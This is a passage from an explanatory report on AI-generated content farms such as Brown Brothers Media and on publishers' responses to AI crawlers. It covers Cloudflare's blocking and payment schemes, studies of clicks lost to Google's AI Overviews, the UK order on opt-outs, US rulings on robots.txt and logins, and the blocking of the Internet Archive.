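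Neither count measures copying itself. NewsGuard's count includes 358 sites that it links to Storm-1516, a pro-Russian influence operation, and a site can also invent stories instead of copying them.

### Brown Brothers Media

A new autoblog has no reputation with readers or search engines, so some operators acquire a site that already has one. Examiner.com had done this with an old news domain, and Kate Knibbs of Wired found an entrepreneur in Serbia who ran more than 2,000 such sites. They included the former site of the Hong Kong newspaper Apple Daily, according to the Online Journalism Awards' *Kate Knibbs covers the Generative AI Media Muck*.

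Brown Brothers Media went further by buying working online publications with an established speciality, such as space travel or parenting advice, and filling them with AI-generated articles. The technology site Futurism reported this on 17 September 2026 in *How Three Brothers Built an AI Slop Empire* (Harrison Dupré and Christian, 2026). The reporters counted many thousands of these articles a month across the company's sites. They also found plagiarism, fabricated reporting and invented authors with false credentials.

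Three Australian brothers, Justin, Lachlan and Brendan Brown, started the company in the early 2020s with a handful of sites, several of which they had founded. They based it in Vietnam and hired freelance writers there and elsewhere in Southeast Asia. Former insiders told Futurism that the company dismissed a large proportion of its writers in 2024 as it turned to AI. Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Here's Every Known Publication Owned by Brown Brothers Media* that it bought more publications as it automated. One was VegOut, whose founder, Maggie Ortlieb, had run it for about ten years. Ortlieb said the new owners had turned it into "just another AI-written content website".

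The company boasted in 2025 that its network had passed 50 million page views a month. That would be more than NPR gets and nearly as many as The Washington Post, according to The A.V. Club's *How one company got caught pumping out AI "journalism"*, which summarised the investigation. Outsiders cannot easily check the figure. If it is right, the company would earn $1 million a month at Kohn's rate of $20 per thousand views, though that rate was his estimate of what autoblogs earned in 2024.

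Most of the traffic seemed to come from Google. Harrison Dupré and Christian (2026), in *That Company That Buys Struggling News Sites*, published screenshots of the company's sites at the top of the "For You" tab in Google News. Google had blamed narrow queries for Cox's examples, but it could not do so here because the tab recommends articles without a query. The tab adapts to its user, though, so reporters who had spent months reading the company's sites may have seen more of them than most people would.

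### Google's rules and their enforcement

Google's current spam policies describe a site like Prototype.Press almost exactly. They prohibit republishing other sites' work with slight changes and scraping feeds to generate pages of little value, including pages that software has reworded or translated. Offending sites may rank lower in search results or disappear from them. Google allows AI-written text, but its guidance on generative AI prohibits using AI to produce many pages "without adding value for users".

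The rules apply less clearly to Brown Brothers Media. The expired domain policy does not obviously cover a publication that is still running when somebody buys it, and the site reputation policy concerns third-party material, whereas this company owned the sites where it published. The policy on scaled content abuse is the closest match, but applying it means judging why somebody made the pages and whether the pages help readers, which is harder than matching a copy to its original.

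Google released a spam update on 24 March 2026 that took effect worldwide in under 20 hours, but it did not disclose what kind of spam the update targeted. On 15 May it clarified that its spam policies also cover the AI answers in its search results, so a site that breaks them risks losing its place there too. PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* (2026) observed that Google often introduces a rule well before it can detect violations on a large scale.

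The Brown Brothers case supports that observation. The rule against scaled content abuse was more than two years old when Futurism's reporters contacted Google about the company. Google gave them a generic comment and did not seem to take any lasting action until the investigation came out. The company started deleting large numbers of articles when the reporters began asking questions, and by 30 September it had stopped publishing, at least for the time being.

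## News publishers and AI crawlers, 2024 to 2026

Publishers also objected to the AI companies' own crawlers, which Google's rules against copying sites did not address. The oldest tool for keeping crawlers out is robots.txt, a file that crawlers follow voluntarily and that Werdmuller preferred to a registration wall. A cooperative crawler reads the file first and skips the pages the site's owner has listed, but a crawler that ignores it receives the same pages as any other visitor. An operator can also run a crawler under a name the owner doesn't know.

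In 2024 publishers used robots.txt mainly against training. That July, 404 Media reported on *Consent in Crisis*, a study by Shayne Longpre and colleagues at the Data Provenance Initiative, a research group that audits AI training data. The researchers checked 14,000 web domains that had supplied text to widely used training datasets. Within a year, new restrictions had closed off at least 5% of the text in one of those datasets, C4, and at least 28% of the text from its most important and actively maintained sources. Terms of service restricted crawling for 45% of C4, so many site owners had stated their objection in a document that crawlers do not normally read.

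Those figures measure what site owners wanted, but some crawlers ignored their wishes. The developer Robb Knight found that the AI company Perplexity ignored robots.txt while claiming to respect it. Wired found Perplexity doing the same on Wired's own site and other Condé Nast sites, according to CJR's *Cloudflare Blocks AI Bots from Scraping Web Content Without Permission* (2025). Perplexity used the pages to generate AI answers to users' questions.

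### Cloudflare's blocks and its attempts to charge

About a fifth of the web uses Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors and can refuse a crawler's request before it reaches the site. On 1 July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI crawlers by default. Until then, site owners had to choose to block them. The Associated Press, Time and The Atlantic were among the publishers that signed up. The Atlantic's chief executive, Nicholas Thompson, complained that AI companies had trained on sites without asking or paying.

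On the same day, Cloudflare started a private trial of "pay per crawl". According to Cloudflare's *Introducing Pay Per Crawl (private beta)* (2025), a site owner set the same price for every page on a site and chose which crawlers had to pay it, and a crawler could accept the price in its request.

A year later Cloudflare was moving away from this model. In *Making AI search smarter*, Conroy pointed out that a crawler might fetch a page once and use it in thousands of answers, or fetch it repeatedly and never use it. Cloudflare is now testing "pay per use". Ceramic.ai, a search company, would pay participating publishers when their work appears in its results, while You.com's system would let an AI agent buy a single article on demand. Conroy called this an experiment and gave no figures for publishers' earnings.

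Mike Masnick, who runs the technology blog Techdirt, doubted in *We’re Walling Off The Open Internet To Stop AI* (2025) that websites would earn much by charging for crawling. He reasoned that developers train models on billions of documents, so even Techdirt's 80,000 articles were probably worth very little. He expected the company collecting the payments to benefit more than the sites. His argument is persuasive for training but less so for AI answers, because a question about this morning's news may depend on one or two articles, and paying per use would reward whoever wrote them.

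Cloudflare has also changed its default block. In July 2026 it divided AI traffic into three categories that site owners could control separately. Cloudflare's *New options to manage AI traffic* (2026) defines Training as collecting material for models, Agent as software acting for a person in real time, and Search as indexing pages to answer questions about them later. AI answers can fall under Search, so a site that refuses only Training may still have its pages used in them.

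Cloudflare planned to block Training and Agent crawlers from 15 September on pages with ads, unless the site's owner objected. The default would apply to new sites and to free customers who had not changed their settings, according to The Next Web's *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline* (2026). The default would also cover crawlers that collect pages for both search and training, including Google's.

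That part of the plan was dropped. In August, Cloudflare introduced a tool that writes robots.txt from an owner's settings, and it told operators of dual-purpose crawlers to disclose more about how they use pages if they wanted to keep their access. Rijo (2026) reported in *Cloudflare blocks opaque AI crawlers from sites that disallow training* that sites funded by advertising would now disallow training by default. On 15 September, Cloudflare announced an arrangement with Apple, Google and Microsoft in *Have it both ways* (2026). Under its "Disallow AI Training" setting, the three companies' crawlers may still fetch pages for search, but robots.txt disallows using them for training. Cloudflare blocks crawlers that only collect training data, such as those of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Amazon. A stricter setting blocks all of these companies' crawlers, but the site then loses its place in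 search.

Rijo (2026) reports in *Cloudflare drops planned Googlebot block for sites refusing AI training* that about 17% of Cloudflare's sites block training and fewer than 1% block search. Evidently, few owners will give up search to keep their work out of a model. The compromise suits them, but it again leaves them relying on three large companies to follow robots.txt. Microsoft does not expect to support the new rule until early 2027, and Cloudflare conceded that robots.txt cannot "stop a crawler that ignores it".

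### AI answers and lost clicks

A publisher may never notice that a developer has trained a model on its articles, but it can notice when it loses readers to an AI answer. Google puts such answers, which it calls AI Overviews, at the top of its search results. In March 2025, the Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 American adults through software they had agreed to install. It then repeated their 68,879 Google searches and found that about 18% produced an AI summary.

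Google users clicked an ordinary search result on 8% of visits to results pages with an AI summary, compared with 15% of visits to pages without one, according to Pew Research Center's *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025). They clicked a source in the summary on only 1% of visits to pages that had one. They ended their browsing session on 26% of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 16% for pages without one.

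This comparison cannot show how many clicks the summaries prevented. Google was much more likely to produce a summary for a question or a long search, and people asking for a simple fact might have left without clicking anyway. Pew also repeated the searches in April, and some results could have changed by then.

A newer experiment, Agarwal and Sen's *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (2026), deals with the first problem. Its participants, 1,065 Americans who used Chrome on a desktop computer, installed a browser extension for two weeks. For some of them, chosen at random, the extension removed AI Overviews and moved the other results up. Others saw Google as usual. On searches that would normally produce an overview, people made 0.61 clicks on ordinary results per search without it and 0.38 with it, a fall of 38%. On searches that would not, the two groups clicked about equally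 often, as expected if the overviews caused the difference.

Agarwal and Sen's June revision put the fall at 39.8%, PPC Land reported. Overviews appeared on about 42% of searches in the experiment, so at the April draft's figures other websites lost roughly ten clicks per 100 searches. People did not search more to compensate, and those who saw the overviews were no more satisfied than those who did not. *AI Summaries in Search and Their Impact on Publisher Traffic* reports that people who clicked through after seeing an overview spent about as long on the sites as other visitors.

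The experiment did not include phones. Its result covers websites of every kind, so news publishers could lose a larger or smaller share. In Pew's data, only 5% of the links in AI summaries went to news sites, the same share as in ordinary results.

### Google's two-purpose crawler

Google has long let sites keep their pages out of training for Gemini, its family of AI models, by listing the name Google-Extended in robots.txt. This doesn't affect their place in search. But Сизов (2026) noted in *Нова політика Cloudflare змушує компанії зі штучним інтелектом платити видавцям за контент* that Googlebot, the main crawler, collects pages for both ordinary results and AI answers. A publisher that blocked Googlebot to avoid the AI answers would risk disappearing from search as well.

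Britain's Competition and Markets Authority ordered Google on 3 June 2026 to let publishers withhold their work from AI answers without losing their place in ordinary search results. Publishers must also be able to refuse its use in fine-tuning, the later training that adjusts an existing model. Google has until early March 2027 to comply and must publish a compliance report every six months, according to 陳 (2026), in *英國要求Google提供AI Overviews獨立退出權限*. The order also covers AI Mode, Google's more conversational search, and requires clear links to the sources of AI answers. CBINEWS's *英国监管机构命令谷歌为发布商提供AI概览退出选项* (2026) reported that Google was testing the controls with a small number of British sites in June and planned to extend them worldwide. The European Union had opened an antitrust investigation into the same features in 2025.

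Publishers may hesitate to use the new chance to opt out. A speaker at an event held by the trade magazine Press Gazette in July warned that it would be a "travesty" if they didn't use it. But publishers that accept new deals with Google cannot opt out of AI indexing (Tobitt, 2026, *'Travesty' if publishers don't take up chance to opt out*). Tim Cowen, a competition lawyer and co-founder of the Movement for an Open Web, objected that the order gives publishers no way to get paid (Stronach, *Study*).

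One publisher's refusal may not bring back many readers either. Agarwal and Sen removed the whole overview from the page, but if a single newspaper opts out, Google can still answer from its competitors' reports, and the newspaper's link stays below that answer. Opting out becomes more valuable if many publishers do it together, or if one of them has information nobody else has reported.

### Logins and robots.txt in US law

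A login is a stronger technical barrier than robots.txt, because it withholds the text itself. American law also treats the two differently, although the recent cases leave many questions unresolved.

The digital publisher Ziff Davis sued OpenAI, alleging that its crawler, GPTBot, had scraped Ziff Davis websites in defiance of robots.txt. One claim was under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim on 15 December 2025. According to Courthouse News, he wrote that robots.txt controlled access no more than a "keep off the grass" sign controls access to a lawn, and that ignoring such an instruction was not circumvention. He also rejected an attempt to revive the claim with new allegations about industry practice and OpenAI's own understanding of robots.txt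 (Stein 2025, *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*).

After the ruling, Ziff Davis could still pursue claims that OpenAI had contributed to copyright infringement and had removed copyright information, according to MLex's *US judge rules for OpenAI, says robots.txt files don't control access* (2025). The ruling did not give OpenAI permission to copy the articles or decide whether robots.txt can matter under other laws. The law professor Eric Goldman found only 17 cases in a legal database that mentioned the file or its older name. His blog post *Are Robots.txt Instructions Legally Binding?* leaves open whether crawlers must obey the file.

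Logins mattered more directly in Meta v. Bright Data, which a federal court in California decided in January 2024, the month 404 Media put up its wall. Bright Data sells scraped data, and Meta accused it of breaking the terms of Facebook and Instagram. Judge Edward Chen ruled that those terms did not prohibit scraping public pages while logged out, and that Meta had not shown Bright Data had scraped anything from behind a login. In May another judge of the same court dismissed X's claims against Bright Data, partly because X was trying to control the copying of posts that its users owned. A newspaper is in a better position because it usually owns its articles and can sue for copyright infringement.

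These decisions suggest that a registration wall has two legal advantages. A publisher can require readers to accept terms that forbid scraping before they can open an account, and a scraper that breaks through the login looks more like it is circumventing an access control. The case would be harder against a scraper that registers normally, because the site has let it in. A publisher can sue only someone it can find, so a lawsuit may be realistic against OpenAI but is much less so against an autoblog's anonymous owner.

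AI agents make it harder to tell readers from scrapers. *There’s a 100% Chance AI Agents Are Already Ruining the Internet* (Koebler, 2026) describes how people can now give an agent access to their email and other accounts. If the agent works in a browser where the reader has already logged in, the website treats it as a registered member and sends the article. The agent can then summarise the article for the reader, which makes a registration wall less effective against AI answers. A bulk scraper still needs its own accounts, and a publisher can limit how many articles each account opens.

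### Publishers that block, sue or license

Publishers have no common strategy. USA Today Co. blocks AI crawlers and has extended its restrictions even to the nonprofit Internet Archive. Ziff Davis is suing. The New York Times agreed in May 2025 to license its journalism to Amazon while it was still suing OpenAI. Licensing brings in money, unlike blocking, and a lawsuit may lead other AI companies to negotiate, but licensing and suing both favour publishers with lawyers and a large archive.

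EUobserver had more modest aims for its registration wall. Its publisher, Alejandro Tauber, had worked with 404 Media's founders at Motherboard. Other sites had often copied EUobserver's articles outright, and the copies had sometimes ranked above the originals. Tauber had not yet seen AI-rewritten versions, so the wall was a precaution against those. He also wanted to reach readers without Google or social networks, and to stop spending time on search optimisation. EUobserver was stricter than 404 Media. A free account allowed three articles a month, and membership started at €1 a month.

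Masnick objects to all such barriers because he expects them to change the web for everyone while leaving the largest technology companies in control of it. He accepts that a site may reasonably block crawlers that gather training data, but he opposes blocking software that fetches a page because a person has asked about it. Cloudflare had created new websites, disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and found that Perplexity could still answer questions about them. It accused Perplexity of using undeclared crawlers, but Masnick considered this closer to using a browser. He uses an AI tool to check his drafts against their source articles, and a ban on fetching pages at a user's request would stop that too.

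The distinction between fetching a page in advance and fetching it on request is useful, but it will not reassure a publisher that depends on advertising or subscriptions. Masnick has already found the articles he asks the tool to check, but somebody who asks Perplexity for the news may never open one, and the publisher then loses the visit in either case.

Cloudflare's new settings give more support to his warning about large companies. A site that chooses "Disallow AI Training" blocks OpenAI's and Anthropic's training crawlers, but Google, Apple and Microsoft still receive its pages on the understanding that they will not train on them. These three companies have this advantage because publishers need their search engines.

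### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive's Wayback Machine keeps dated copies of web pages, including many that have since changed or vanished. By May 2026, more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the Archive's access, according to a Nieman Lab analysis quoted in Techdirt's *340 Local News Outlets Now Blocking The Internet Archive* (2026). Many belonged to five of the country's seven largest local newspaper owners: USA Today Co., McClatchy, Advance Local, MediaNews Group and Tribune Publishing. The New York Times and The Guardian had restricted the Archive earlier.

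The publishers feared that AI companies would take training data from the Archive's copies. The concern is reasonable, because blocking a crawler on a publisher's own site achieves little if the same crawler can collect the articles elsewhere. It is strongest for articles that ordinary visitors cannot read in full. If an article is public, a scraper that ignores robots.txt can take it directly from the newspaper, so blocking the Archive protects it much less.

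Blocking the Archive immediately harms local reporters. B.J. Mendelson edits The Monroe Gazette, a newsletter for a part of New York State with little other local news, and relies on archived stories from newspapers that have closed or barely function. More than 200 journalists signed a petition defending the Archive. Karl Bode, who wrote Techdirt's article, said website owners had deleted the vast majority of his own work over several decades. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, which considers AI training generally lawful, has argued that blocking the Archive damages the historical record without stopping AI companies.

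Longpre, whose study had measured the spread of restrictions, shared some of this concern. CJR quoted his warning that readers were meeting "logins, subscription demands, and captchas" as sites tried to keep crawlers out. A registration wall can shut out the Archive just as a deliberate block would, because the Archive's crawler has no account.

The Archive has tried to compromise with publishers by restricting bulk downloads and working with Cloudflare to watch for bots. It has also begun teaching newsrooms to preserve their own work, together with the journalism organisations Poynter and Investigative Reporters and Editors. The programme is starting with 33 outlets and aims to reach 300 by the end of 2027. The training would help newspapers whose owners want to keep an archive, but if a newspaper blocks the Archive and later closes, its stories may survive only as long as its last owner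 chooses to store them.
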